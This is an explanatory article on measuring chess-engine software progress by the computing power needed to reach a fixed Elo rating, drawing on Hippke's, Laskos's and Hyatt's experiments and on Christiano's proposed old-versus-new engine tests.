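# Measuring algorithmic progress in chess engines by the computing power needed to reach a fixed strength, 1995 to the present

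## What does it mean to measure chess software by the computing power it needs?

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. Engines have grown far stronger since the mid-1990s. In 1997 IBM needed a special-purpose supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games. Today an engine on a home computer would beat any human. Faster computers and better programs both contributed to this rise, and a table of ratings does not separate their effects. One way to isolate the programs' contribution is to measure how much computing power each one needs to reach the same playing strength. If a 2020 engine matches a 1995 engine with a hundredth of the computation, better software has reduced the computing power needed for that strength by a factor of 100.

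### How an engine uses computing power

Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, divides an engine into a search, an evaluation and a board representation that generates legal moves. The evaluation turns a position into a number, traditionally in hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop counts for 300 to 350, a rook for about 500 and a queen for 850 to 1,000, and the engine adjusts the total for things like king safety and advanced pawns. Programmers long wrote these rules by hand. In 2020 Stockfish, a free engine with many contributors, switched to NNUE, a small neural network that scores positions and runs fast on ordinary processors. According to *General terms*, the Stockfish developers' glossary, NNUE added hundreds of rating points but made evaluation slightly slower.

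An evaluation alone doesn't account for the next move, so it counts a queen in full even if the opponent is about to capture it. The engine therefore tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on. It scores the positions at the end and works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Each position it visits is a node, and each move by one side is a ply of depth. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves. At 35 moves per position, a complete search to six plies ends in about 1.8 billion positions. At a million nodes per second, that search takes half an hour, and a search to eight plies would take 26 days.

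Engines search deeper by pruning, or skipping branches of the search. The safest kind, alpha-beta search, does this without changing the result. Suppose the engine knows that its first candidate move leads to a score of 3, and then finds a reply to its second candidate that holds the score to 2. It can skip the other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. Regan describes the effect using the branching factor, the number by which the node count multiplies with each extra ply, which alpha-beta with well-ordered moves reduces to about 6.

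Riskier methods reduce the search further. Late move reductions search the less promising moves to a smaller depth. Null-move search lets one side move twice in a row, and if that does not rescue its position, the engine abandons the line. Regan credits these two ideas with much of the gain in strength that came from software, and they bring the branching factor below 2. The Stockfish FAQ gives a figure of 1.5 for version 15.1 at high depths. At a nominal depth of twenty plies, a branching factor of 6 means 3.7 quadrillion nodes, while a factor of 2 means about a million. The smaller search is less thorough, and Stockfish's developers acknowledge that it overlooks some short checkmates that a full search would find. But it saves so much computation that the engine is still much stronger overall.

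Engines also use memory to avoid repeating work. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so an engine keeps a table of the positions it has already searched and looks up their results.

An engine deepens its search one ply at a time, so it has a move ready whenever its time runs out. The time control, the rule for how much thinking time each side gets, therefore sets how much computing the engine can do on a given machine. In Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), a control of 40 moves in 15 minutes gives 22.5 seconds per move. An older AMD processor that runs Stockfish 8 at 777,000 nodes per second searches 17.5 million nodes in that time. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) does the same calculation for a blitz game with two minutes per side plus one second per move. Over 40 moves that is 4 seconds per move, in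 which a newer Intel chip running at 9.2 million nodes per second searches 36.8 million nodes. The engine searches about twice as many nodes per move in the fast game on the newer chip as in the slow game on the older one, so a time control shows how much computing was used only if the machine's speed is also known.

CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists), a volunteer group that plays engines against each other and publishes the ratings, corrects for differences in processor speed. According to Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, its testers time Stockfish 10 on each machine and adjust the game clock to match a reference processor, an Intel i7-4770K.

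### Ratings

Playing strength comes as an Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for human players. It predicts the average score between two players from the difference d between their ratings, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the standard formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, or 64 points from 100 games. A lead of 400 gives 0.91, or ten points for every one the opponent scores. A lead of 900 gives 0.994, so the weaker player can expect to draw about one game in 100 and lose the rest. The constant 400 in the formula is a convention. According to University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), Elo wanted a 200-point gap, the width of a "class" in an older American system, to mean a score of about 75%, and the formula gives 76%.

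The curve flattens at the top, so large gaps are hard to measure directly. One draw and 99 losses imply a gap of about 920 points, while three draws and 97 losses imply about 730, and the two extra draws could be luck. CCRL's testing rules therefore advise against pairing engines about 400 points apart. To place a 1995 engine and a current one on the same scale, an experimenter must either compare them through a chain of intermediate opponents or handicap the stronger engine until the games are close.

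Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so every list fixes one player's rating as an anchor. Banks's update has Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one CCRL list and at 3829 on another. Both lists use rearranged starting positions, but each has its own opponents and scale. On the human scale, 2500 is the mark of a grandmaster and Magnus Carlsen's peak is 2882. Regan points out that games between computers do not connect to the human system, although engine lists use similar-looking numbers. Within a single list, the formula works reasonably well. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked it on nearly 100,000 CCRL games and found only modest errors, mainly that it ignores the advantage of moving first and underrates the favourite.

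### From ratings to a compute ratio

An engine's compute-to-strength curve can be found by measuring its rating at several fixed numbers of nodes per move. Hippke did this for Stockfish 8, a version from 2016. Its rating on CCRL's scale was 3302 with 17.5 million nodes per move, about 2800 with 68,300 nodes, and about 1900 with 4,300 nodes.

The same curve also gives the price of a rating: 2800 costs Stockfish 8 roughly 68,000 nodes per move. Call that price C(L), where L is the reference level, the playing strength that the comparison holds fixed. For an old engine and a new one, the compute ratio at level L is

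G(L) = C_old(L) / C_new(L)

A ratio of 100 means that the old engine needs a hundred times as much computing power as the new one to play equally well. If T years separate the two engines and the ratio grew at a steady pace, it doubled once in every

T · ln 2 / ln G

years. Take an invented case. An engine from 1995 needs 64 million nodes per move to reach 2800, and an engine from 2019 needs 1 million. The ratio is 64, which is six doublings in 24 years, so the doubling time is four years. With only two engines this is an average, and it would come out the same if all the progress had happened in a single year.

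The more familiar comparison runs both engines on equal hardware and reports the gap in rating. In the 2026 announcement of Stockfish 19, the developers reported a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18, which corresponds to an expected score of about 56%. On a graph of rating against computing power, this gap is the vertical distance between the two engines' curves, in Elo points. The compute ratio is the horizontal distance, expressed as a multiple of computing power. Converting between them requires the slope, which is the rating gained per doubling of computing power. A 44-point lead is equivalent to a factor of 1.5 in computing power if each doubling adds 70 points, but a factor of 4.6 if each doubling adds only 20.

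Developers occasionally publish both an Elo gain and a speedup at equal quality. For Stockfish 17 they reported a gain of up to 46 Elo over version 16, and said users could analyse games at least 6 times faster than with version 14 at roughly the same quality. Computer Chess Index (2026) lists release dates 3.2 years apart for versions 14 and 17, so a factor of 6 would mean that speed at equal quality doubled about every 1.2 years or less. The announcement gives no test conditions for that factor, and it concerns play at the very top of the strength scale, so it is not a safe guide to progress in the 1990s.

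### Christiano's two tests

Two reference levels are natural for comparing engines across decades: the strength of the old engine and the strength of the new one, each running on computers of its own time. In July 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test at each level in a forum post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He wanted evidence on how easily research improves software, as a guide to what might happen once AI systems do much of the research on AI. He did not think chess was the most relevant domain for this, but it has an unusually long history and a consistent measure of performance.

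In the scaled-down test, the old engine runs on its usual hardware and the experimenter slows the new engine until it equals the old one. In the scaled-up test, the new engine runs on its usual hardware and the old engine gets more computing power until it catches up. Christiano wrote "beat" in his post where these definitions use "equal", but in the discussion below it he described scaling the engines until they are well matched. As an example, he supposed that the new engine might win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete. In the notation above, these would be ratios of 100 at the old engine's level and 10,000 at the new engine's level.

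It is useful to run both tests because they measure different things. The scaled-down test measures how much better programmers have become at writing engines that play well on a small computer, as the old engine's programmers were trying to do. It will understate progress if people stopped working on that problem. The scaled-up test also includes adaptation, the software gains that appear only on the larger computers for which later programmers designed their engines. Christiano expected the two ratios to differ, and they have in the experiments so far.

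Christiano's default for the old engine was the version of Fritz, a commercial program, that won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship, with that event's hardware and time control. For the new engine, he named the version of Stockfish that had won Season 20 of the long-running Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Stockfish has continued to win TCEC, taking its 19th title in Season 29, which ended in April 2026 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). For the scaled-down test, Christiano wanted whichever modern engine plays best on a tiny computer, even if it was a different program. He said in the discussion that he had pictured a version of Stockfish from before NNUE.

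Several of Christiano's conditions are meant to keep hidden computing power out of the result. On the old hardware, the new engine may use only as much memory as the old machine had, since a bigger table of stored positions saves work. He was unsure how memory should grow in the scaled-up test, and suggested raising it in proportion to speed because he had no more realistic rule. Opening books store prepared first moves, and endgame tables store perfect play for positions with few pieces left. According to Regan, the complete tables for seven pieces take up 140 terabytes and came from a supercomputer in Moscow. An engine that consults them benefits from a huge calculation that its running time doesn't include. Christiano preferred to exclude such aids, along with heuristics learned from very large numbers of games, if they took more computing than the old engine's makers could have used.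 Failing that, he wanted an estimate of their effect. Hippke replied that books and endgame tables typically matter little.

Christiano also proposed checking the head-to-head result against a third engine, in case it reflected a quirk of how the two main engines played each other. He asked for ordinary consumer processors, and hoped that the uncertainty in comparing old and new ones would be only about a factor of 2.

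Christiano offered at least 1,000 dollars for any plausible version of the experiment and 10,000 for a clean, convincing and transparent one, with a waiting period so that others could replicate or criticise it. It soon emerged that Hippke had run much of the scaled-down half in August 2020. Christiano said he would probably pay 1,000 dollars for that work and listed what would have earned more: the old engine on new hardware, the raw data, and tighter control of memory and endgame tables. His ideal design would measure the speed of both engines on both machines and plot each engine's rating against nodes per move, with old and with new amounts of memory. Those graphs are compute-to-strength curves, so readers could use them to find the ratio at any level.

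### Why start in 1995

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has a rating list that begins in 1984, before Fritz, so by 1995 there was already a decade of ratings for comparison. The leader in 1984 was a dedicated chess computer with a 4 MHz processor, rated 1631. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes the list as based on thousands of games played at tournament time controls on standard hardware.

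The engines are the harder part, because from the late 1970s until Deep Blue, most of the strongest chess machines generated moves with custom circuits, and it is hard to convert a custom circuit's work into operations on an ordinary processor. Fritz ran on a PC and won the 1995 championship, where IBM's team scored 3.5 out of 5 with its special hardware. Fritz is therefore a fair sample of the best that programmers could do with a home computer.

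The measurement also requires copies of old programs that still run. Cray Blitz was world champion in 1983, but the oldest available copy dates from 1989 and does not support the protocol that modern testing tools use. Harry Nelson, who co-wrote the program, no longer has the 1983 source code. In the late 1990s, engines became separate programs that communicate with a chessboard display through a standard protocol, so a script can now play them against each other for thousands of games. Hippke got Fritz 5, from 1998, working on modern Windows "with some headache". Modern engines without NNUE can also run within the memory of a late-1990s PC, which the scaled-down test requires.

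Starting in 1995 also means comparing hardware of very different speeds. In the figures Hippke collected, Stockfish 8 searches 6,200 nodes per second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 and 71.5 million on an AMD processor from 2021, about 11,500 times as many. He warned that matching speeds to years this far back could be wrong by a factor of a few. At 22.5 seconds per move, the Pentium searches about 140,000 nodes and the AMD chip about 1.6 billion.

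## How does one engine's strength grow with computing power?

The 2021 AMD processor is 11,500 times as fast as the 1995 Pentium, a difference of 13.5 doublings in computing power. Estimates of the gain from one doubling run from 50 Elo points to about 100, so the faster computer could add 675 to 1,350 points if every doubling added the same amount. The experiments show that the gain varies with how much computing power the engine already had, which opponent it faces and how often the games end in draws.

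### From nodes to depth to rating

A search to depth d visits roughly b^d nodes, where b is the branching factor. With N nodes per move, an engine therefore reaches a depth of about ln N / ln b, and each doubling of N adds ln 2 / ln b plies. If every ply adds s rating points, each doubling adds

s · ln 2 / ln b

points, and the rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. The step from nodes to depth is simple arithmetic, as long as b stays constant. The claim that every ply is worth the same number of points needs evidence.

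Ken Thompson tested how strength grows with search depth in the 1970s by playing copies of his chess machine Belle against each other in twenty-game matches. The copies differed only in search depth. Belle at three plies scored 4 points out of 20 against Belle at four plies, which implies a gap of about 240 Elo. Two more points for the loser would have cut the estimate to about 150, so a single match gives only a rough estimate. According to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), Thompson's whole series showed a gain of about 200 points per ply between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. Above 2,000, at around seven plies, the gain per ply shrank. Monty Newborn later found a similar slowdown at greater depths.

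David Levy and Newborn estimated in 1991 that searching one more ply takes six times the speed, or about 2.6 doublings. They pointed out that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 points for each ply that faster hardware added. Together, these figures give about 77 points per doubling. Grace objects that this would mean better software contributed almost nothing in those eleven years, and that the best programs were rated above 2,000 for most of the period, where Thompson's results predict smaller gains.

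Searching one ply deeper takes much less extra computing than it did then. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* reports Ed Schröder's estimate that his engine ProDeo needs only twice the time for each extra ply. *Useful data*, on the Stockfish developers' wiki, gives node counts for Stockfish 18 (January 2026) that rise tenfold between depths 20 and 30 in a search from the starting position. That is 26% more nodes per ply, so doubling the nodes adds about three plies. These are nominal plies, searched with heavy pruning, and each adds less strength than one of Belle's. In matches reported on the same page between copies of Stockfish searching one ply apart, the deeper copy led by 191 points at depth 8 but by only 52 at depth 18.

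In a test of Komodo 9.3, a strong engine of the mid-2010s, rating did not rise in a straight line with each doubling of time. In *Doubling of time control*, fastgm played the engine against itself with one side getting twice the time, over eight doublings from 0.2 seconds per move to 50. Each match had 3,000 games, from 1,500 openings with colours reversed, and the longest took 5,700 hours of engine time. Every doubling added between 1.65 and 1.95 plies, with no downward trend, so depth grew with the logarithm of time. But the rating gains fell steadily: 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points. One ply was worth about 80 points at the fastest time control and 27 at the slowest.

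### Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3

Hippke's test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* covers a wider range. He started from Stockfish 8's CCRL rating of 3302 at 17.5 million nodes per move. He then played the engine against a copy with half the time and subtracted the measured gap to get the copy's rating. That copy then played one with half its own time, and so on. The table shows his results beside those from *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, in which Laskos ran a similar test in 2013 on Houdini 3, a leading commercial engine. Laskos fixed the number of nodes instead of the time, and his node counts are within about 7% of Hippke's.

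| Thousand nodes per move | Stockfish 8 rating | Points lost in this halving, Stockfish 8 | Points lost in the nearest halving, Houdini 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17,476.4 | 3302 | | |
| 8,738.2 | 3288 | 14 | |
| 4,369.1 | 3268 | 20 | 78 |
| 2,184.5 | 3240 | 28 | 79 |
| 1,092.3 | 3205 | 35 | 93 |
| 546.1 | 3097 | 108 | 115 |
| 273.1 | 3030 | 67 | 134 |
| 136.5 | 2977 | 53 | 136 |
| 68.3 | 2802 | 175 | 156 |
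| 34.1 | 2716 | 86 | 179 |
| 17.1 | 2439 | 277 | 208 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 201 | 237 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | 335 | 280 |

Both engines lose far more from a halving when they start with few nodes. Houdini's losses rise smoothly as its node count falls, reaching 303 points for the halving to 2,000 nodes. Laskos played 5,000 games for each of the six smallest steps, about 2,000 for each of the next three and about 1,000 for each of the rest. His least certain figures have a margin of error of about ±13 points at 95% confidence.

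Stockfish 8's losses vary much more from step to step. Hippke played 100 games per step in the upper half of the table and 1,000 in the lower half. If 60% of the games were draws, the margin of error over 100 games is about 43 points either way, so the losses of 14, 20, 28 and 35 could each be close to zero or well above 50. They average 24 points per halving, give or take 22. That is lower than any common rule of thumb, but the four results are too imprecise to confirm the smooth sequence they seem to show. Stockfish's developers typically use tens of thousands of games to measure differences between strong engines.

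Sampling error can't explain the jumps at lower computing power. With 1,000 games the margin is about 20 points, yet one halving lowered the rating by 175 points and the next by only 86. The clock may be responsible. Hippke's machine searched roughly 7.8 million nodes per second, so if he kept halving the clock, the weaker side had about 9 milliseconds per move in the first of those two matches and half a millisecond in the final match of the series. With so little time, small delays in the operating system or the program running the match could change how much the engine searches. Laskos avoided this problem by fixing the number of nodes instead of the time.

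The upper end of the Stockfish 8 curve also seems too flat. *Useful data* records a 1,000-game match in which an older Stockfish with eight times the thinking time beat a copy of itself by 218 points, plus or minus 16. The slower side had 480 seconds per game plus 4.8 seconds per move, against 60 plus 0.6. At a million nodes per second, that is about 17 million nodes per move against 2 million. Over nearly the same range, Hippke's table shows a gain of only 62 points. The combined margin of error for his three steps there is about 75 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is the choice of openings. The Stockfish test took its starting positions from a file, but Hippke's published sample command doesn't include one. Two copies of one engine that always begin from the normal starting position are likely to repeat themselves and draw.

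### Fifty points per doubling or a hundred?

In *Elo versus speed*, Osterlund cites an "old rule" that each doubling of speed adds 50 to 70 Elo points. He had rewritten his engine in a faster programming language, which roughly doubled its speed, and early tests suggested a much larger gain than the rule predicts. Hippke compared his results with the usual figure of 70 points and later called that figure "forum wisdom that is perhaps not the last word."

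Grace used SSDF's 2008 change of test computers as an independent check. The new computers had twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and ran 64-bit instead of 32-bit software. The average rating rose by 120 points. Grace allowed 30 to 60 points for each doubling of cores and 30 for the 64-bit software, which left little or nothing for the doubling of speed. She considers this close to the folk values of 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors. But those values add up to 140 points for one doubling of speed and two of cores, even before counting the change to 64-bit software.

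A higher figure comes from Stockfish's own tests. To turn rating gains into savings of computing power, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use the formula

speed-up = exp(ΔE / 142.987)

where ΔE is the gain in Elo. Turned around, the gain is 142.987 times the natural logarithm of the speed-up, which makes a doubling worth 99 points. They applied this to Stockfish's progress from 2013 to 2024, on the advice of a major contributor to the project.

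The constant rests on three measurements. In games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, *Useful data* lists gains of 4.67, 12.20 and 20.85 points for speed-ups of 4%, 8% and 16%. A least-squares line fitted to these points and forced through zero has a slope of exactly 142.987. Each measurement has an error of about 2.6 points, so the slope is uncertain by about 15, and the value of a doubling by about 10 points. The same page gives a steeper slope for games of 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, equivalent to about 146 points per doubling.

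The larger problem is that no speed-up in the data exceeds 16%. For an eightfold speed-up, the formula predicts a gain of 297 points, but the eightfold match at the same starting time control gave 218, or 73 per doubling. So the slope of 99 points per doubling applies to small speed-ups from that time control, and the curve flattens soon afterwards.

These figures therefore differ largely because they measure different parts of a curve. Houdini 3's gain per doubling falls from 303 points to 156 and then 78 as it searches more nodes. Laskos estimated from a fitted curve that a doubling added about 70 points at CCRL's time control of 40 moves in 4 minutes, 55 at 40 moves in 40 minutes and 45 at 40 moves in two hours. The old rule of 50 to 70 points fits those conditions well.

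Engines also differ at equal node counts. When Christiano asked Hippke why Stockfish 8's curve flattened so early, Hippke suggested that developers tune engines for searches of millions of nodes per move, and he thought nobody optimises for fewer. Major competitions use long games, and even the fast games used to test code changes allow a few million nodes per move.

### Draws and opponents

Draws account for a large part of the flattening. Frequent draws pull the score towards 50% and shrink the measured gap, even if the stronger side wins most of the decisive games. In Laskos's test, the share of drawn games rose from 16% at the smallest step to 64% at the largest. If one applies the formula only to wins and losses, Houdini's gain per doubling falls from 416 points to 247, a much gentler decline than the one from 303 to 78 with draws included.

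For Gaviota, a weaker engine, the decline almost disappears when draws are excluded. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair measured the gain from doubling its nodes per move, starting from between 2,000 and 128,000. The gain fell from 194 Elo points to 124 with draws included, and from 265 to 245 without them. In the same discussion, the programmer H. G. Muller suggested starting games from positions on the brink of being won or lost, so that a small advantage in play would affect the result.

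The Stockfish developers have since run tests with openings of this kind. In *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 (2021) gets progressively more time against Stockfish 17 (2024), in matches of about 72,000 games. They used a set of unbalanced openings, which favour one side, and a more conventional set.

| Stockfish 14's time per game, in seconds | Gain with unbalanced openings | Per doubling | Gain with conventional openings | Per doubling |
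|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| From 10 to 80 | 183 | 61 | 123 | 41 |
| From 60 to 480 | 118 | 39 | 64 | 21 |

The extra time added per move grew in the same proportion. Both columns use the same engines and the same increase in time, but the slope is one and a half to nearly two times as steep with unbalanced openings. There were too many games for chance to explain the difference.

The measured gain also depends on the opponent. Increasing the thinking time eightfold from 60 seconds added 218 points when the older Stockfish played its own copy, but at most 118 when Stockfish 14 played Stockfish 17. The versions and openings differ, so the comparison is rough, but self-play probably exaggerates the benefit of extra search. A second test by Laskos, in *Elo points gain from doubling time*, also suggests this. He kept Houdini 3 at one second per move and doubled Komodo 5's time in three steps,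 from half a second to four seconds. Komodo gained 107, 93 and 81 points, with at least 2,000 games at each setting. These gains are somewhat smaller than those fastgm found for Komodo 9.3 in self-play at similar times per move, although fastgm tested a later version and possibly used a different computer.

These differences greatly affect any conversion from Elo to computing power. Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 points at equal time in the 60-second games with unbalanced openings. With the constant 142.987, that lead converts to a speed-up of 3.1. But even with eight times as much time, Stockfish 14 was 46 points behind, and the developers put the break-even point at about sixteen times as much.

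### The newest versions

Measurements on Stockfish versions from 2025 and 2026 cover shorter stretches of the curve. *Useful data* reports self-play tests of a 20% time advantage for every major version from 5 to 17.1 (March 2025). The advantage was worth 31 ± 10 points for Stockfish 5 over 2,000 games and 29 ± 4 points for Stockfish 17.1 over 8,000 games, with the versions in between ranging from 28 to 39. A little extra time is therefore worth about as much to a recent Stockfish as to one from a decade ago. If the 20% means extra time, the result for 17.1 corresponds to 110 points per doubling, although this slope again comes from a small step in self-play.

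An earlier tournament on the same page gave a different result. Stockfish versions 7 to 15 all played each other in very fast games, and each version entered twice, once with normal time and once with the 20% advantage. With unbalanced openings, the advantage gave Stockfish 7 an extra 38 points but Stockfish 15 only 25. Most opponents in this tournament were other versions, and Stockfish 15 was already far ahead of many of them.

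Computer Chess Index rates Stockfish versions at short, long and very long time controls. Stockfish 18 leads Stockfish 11, from January 2020, by 395 points at the short control, 244 at the long one and 225 at the very long one. The gap narrows with extra time, as expected if both versions' strength curves flatten. The software advantage measured in computing power may not shrink, however, because each point takes more computing power to gain where the curve is flatter. In the matches between Stockfish 14 and 17, the older version needed about six times as much time as the newer one to break even in the 10-second games, and about sixteen times as much in the 60-second games.

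### Straight line, double logarithm or ceiling?

The simplest model of the whole curve is a straight line in the logarithm of computing power, where every doubling adds the same number of rating points. If the rating instead grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, each doubling adds less than the one before, but the rating still rises without limit. In a third model, the rating approaches a maximum, and each doubling reduces the remaining gap by a fixed fraction. Some maximum must exist, because no amount of search can improve on perfect play.

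The table below shows the least-squares fit of each shape to Hippke's thirteen ratings. The last column extends each fit by six doublings, to 1.1 billion nodes per move, which is in the range of what the 2021 AMD processor searches at tournament speed.

| Shape | Typical error in the fit | Predicted rating at 1.1 billion nodes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Straight line: a + b · ln N | 158 points | 4,170 |
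| Double logarithm: a + b · ln ln N | 56 points | 3,675 |
| Ceiling: R − A · N^(−c) | 23 points | 3,380 |

The straight line fails over this range, because it is more than 200 points too high at the top, more than 300 too high at the bottom and too low in the middle. The double logarithm fits better, but how well depends on the unit for N. The figures in the table use thousands of nodes, and using single nodes raises the typical error to 120 points. The ceiling model fits best, with a maximum near 3,400, only about 100 points above the highest measured rating. But it has one more free parameter than the other two, and its maximum depends heavily on the four matches at the top of the table, which are the least reliable.

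Houdini's data imply a much higher ceiling. Laskos fitted a curve to the gain per doubling, summed the gains from all future doublings and got a maximum of about 4,870 on CCRL's scale, some 1,700 points above Houdini 3's rating at 40 moves in 40 minutes. He also offered a rule of thumb that a doubling from N nodes adds 18,100 / (ln N)² points. The rule closely matches his measurements at both ends of the range, giving 313 points at 2,000 nodes and 78 at 4.1 million. But when another forum member summed the rule's gains, the total came to only 4,540 or 4,590, depending on where the sum began. Both formulas fit the measured range, but their limits differ by about 300 points.

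The Komodo 9.3 results are just as ambiguous. Ajedrecista, the forum member who had summed Laskos's rule, fitted a growth curve that levels off 863 points above the fastest setting, or 97 above the slowest one tested. On that curve, the next four doublings add 33, 20, 11 and 7 points. But over the eight measured doublings, each gain was on average 86% of the one before. If that pattern continued, further doublings would add about 320 points in total.

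The choice of curve shape hardly matters within the measured range, where one can interpolate between neighbouring measurements. It matters a great deal in the scaled-up test, which gives an old engine more computing power than it was designed for. If the old engine starts 400 rating points behind the new one, it needs about 50 times the computing power to catch up if each doubling adds 70 points, and about 1,000 times if each doubling adds 40. If its strength levels off below the new engine's rating, no amount of computing power is enough.

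## How much of the rise in chess ratings came from software?

Chess programmers had argued for years before Christiano's proposal about how much of the rise in ratings to credit to faster computers and how much to better programs. The usual way to divide the credit is to estimate how many Elo points a doubling of speed adds, multiply by the number of doublings in the period, and call the rest software. If the best rating rose by R points while computers became H times as fast, and each doubling adds s points, then

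software's share = 1 − (s · log₂ H) / R

The formula treats s as a constant, although the gain per doubling shrinks as an engine searches more nodes.

In *Strength improvements due to software rather than hardware*, Constance asked a forum about his AI lecturer's view that hardware deserved most of the credit. One reply started with a dedicated chess computer from about 1990, which had a 12 MHz processor and a rating near 2200. Doubling its clock speed seven times, to about 1,600 MHz, would raise the rating to between 2550 and 2690 at 50 to 70 points per doubling. The best engines were rated about 600 points higher still, so the poster called the split fairly even, with programming slightly ahead. But clock speed understates hardware progress, because newer processors do more work per cycle and have several cores. For one engine, the hardware speed-up between 1995 and 2010 alone came to ten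 doublings. The three extra doublings, at 60 points each, would move 180 points from software to hardware.

### Crafty against its 1995 version

That engine was Crafty. Its author, Robert Hyatt, who had also co-written Cray Blitz, thought hardware accounted for most of the rise in ratings. In 2010 he tested this and posted the results under the name bob, in *Final results*. He played Crafty 10.18, from 1995, and the then-current version, 23.4, against the same opponents on the same hardware, with the same starting positions and time control. Each version played two runs of 30,000 games. The new version was rated 2851 and 2848 and the old one 2491 and 2490, so fifteen years of programming had added about 360 points.

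To measure the hardware gain, Hyatt compared the old version's speed on machines from the two dates. It searched 20,000 nodes per second on a 90 MHz Pentium and 30 million on a six-core Intel i7. Cores that search the same position together duplicate some work, and Hyatt estimated that each core after the first adds only 0.7 of a core's useful work. Six cores then do the work of 4.5, which reduces the 30 million nodes per second to 22.5 million useful ones, or 1,125 times the Pentium's speed. Hyatt rounded this to 1,024, which is ten doublings.

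Hyatt measured the value of a doubling by giving the old version less time while its opponents kept theirs. At half the usual time it lost 76 points, and at a quarter it lost another 88. He took 80 points as a rough average, so ten doublings were worth 800. Software's 360 points were 31% of the combined 1,160, and he concluded that software had contributed one third and hardware two thirds. VandeWettering (2014) repeated this split in a blog post, *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, though he had expected software to matter more.

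The 360 points are a direct measurement from a very large sample, while the 800 points are extrapolated from two halvings of speed to ten. The second halving lowered the rating by 12 points more than the first, and if the loss kept growing at that pace, ten halvings would lower it by 1,300 points. But doublings above the speed Hyatt tested would probably add fewer than 76 points each. He did not particularly trust either total and suspected that both were too large, but he expected their ratio to hold. It is hard to see why, since an error in the extrapolation would change the 800 points but not the 360.

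Another forum member pointed out that Crafty's progress understated the progress of chess software as a whole, because Crafty had fallen behind its rivals. Two versions of it finished third and fourth in a world microcomputer championship in 1996, but by 2010 the leading engine, Rybka, was 200 to 300 points ahead. Adding Rybka's lead to the 360 points raises software's share to between 41% and 45%. Hyatt agreed that hardware's advantage over software would then be much smaller.

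A programmer of the engine Komodo, posting as Don, had already drawn the opposite conclusion from Hyatt's interim results in *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, crediting software with more of the progress than hardware. The interim results showed a gain of 377 points, though the old version had played only 1,327 games by then. Don added 300 points for Rybka and calculated that, at 60 points per doubling of speed, a computer would have to be about 2,500 times faster to gain the same 677 points. Hyatt's estimate of the hardware speed-up at that stage was 1,500 times.

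An earlier argument, in January 2009, covered the ten years between Fritz 5 and Rybka. Rybka was 622 rating points stronger on equal hardware. Hyatt estimated that hardware had become 200 times faster, while Laskos thought 75 times was the best estimate. In *Hardware vs Software*, Dirt asked whether Hyatt's figure should be lower because programs running on several cores duplicate some work. Hyatt replied that this was a fault of the software, so the full speed-up should count as hardware. In 2010, however, he deducted the same loss from hardware by counting six cores as 4.5.

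| Calculation | Software points | Hardware speed-up | Points per doubling | Hardware points | Software's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crafty alone, 1995–2010 | 360 | 1,024 | 80 | 800 | 31% |
| Crafty plus Rybka's lead | 560–660 | 1,024 | 80 | 800 | 41–45% |
| Don's version | 677 | 1,500 | 60 | 633 | 52% |
| Fritz 5 to Rybka, Hyatt's speed-up | 622 | 200 | 75 | 573 | 52% |
| Fritz 5 to Rybka, Laskos's speed-up | 622 | 75 | 75 | 467 | 57% |

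The participants disagreed most sharply about how much faster hardware had become. Don objected that the 90 MHz Pentium was not the best computer of 1995, while the i7 was close to the best of 2010. He also thought Crafty made new hardware look unusually good, because its design suits 64-bit processors. In his own test with another engine, Rebel, one modern processor was only about 100 times as fast as the old one. Hyatt answered that he had chosen the kind of machine nearly everyone used, and that a comparison of the best machines would have to include Deep Blue or a Cray supercomputer and would show no improvement in hardware at all.

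### Longer records

In 2013, Grace studied a longer period by collecting the top ratings from archived lists by CCRL, SSDF and a third group, CEGT, and adding estimates for well-known programs back to the 1960s. L. Stephen Coles, one of her sources, calculated in 1994 that ratings had risen by about 40 points a year since 1960. The top year-end rating on SSDF's list rose by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. Grace called the estimates of hardware's effect very noisy, but consistent with hardware causing about half of all progress.

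Grace compared two versions of Rybka on equivalent hardware as evidence that software progress was substantial. Version 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was rated 2,892, and version 4.1 was rated 3,102. Grace gives the gap as 204 points, but these ratings differ by 210. The top engine on CCRL's main list in 2013 was rated 256 points above Rybka 1.1 with the same number of processors. That is about 37 points a year from software alone, or nearly three quarters of the long-run trend of 50 points a year. But almost all of this gain came in a single jump, so Grace did not extend the yearly rate to earlier decades.

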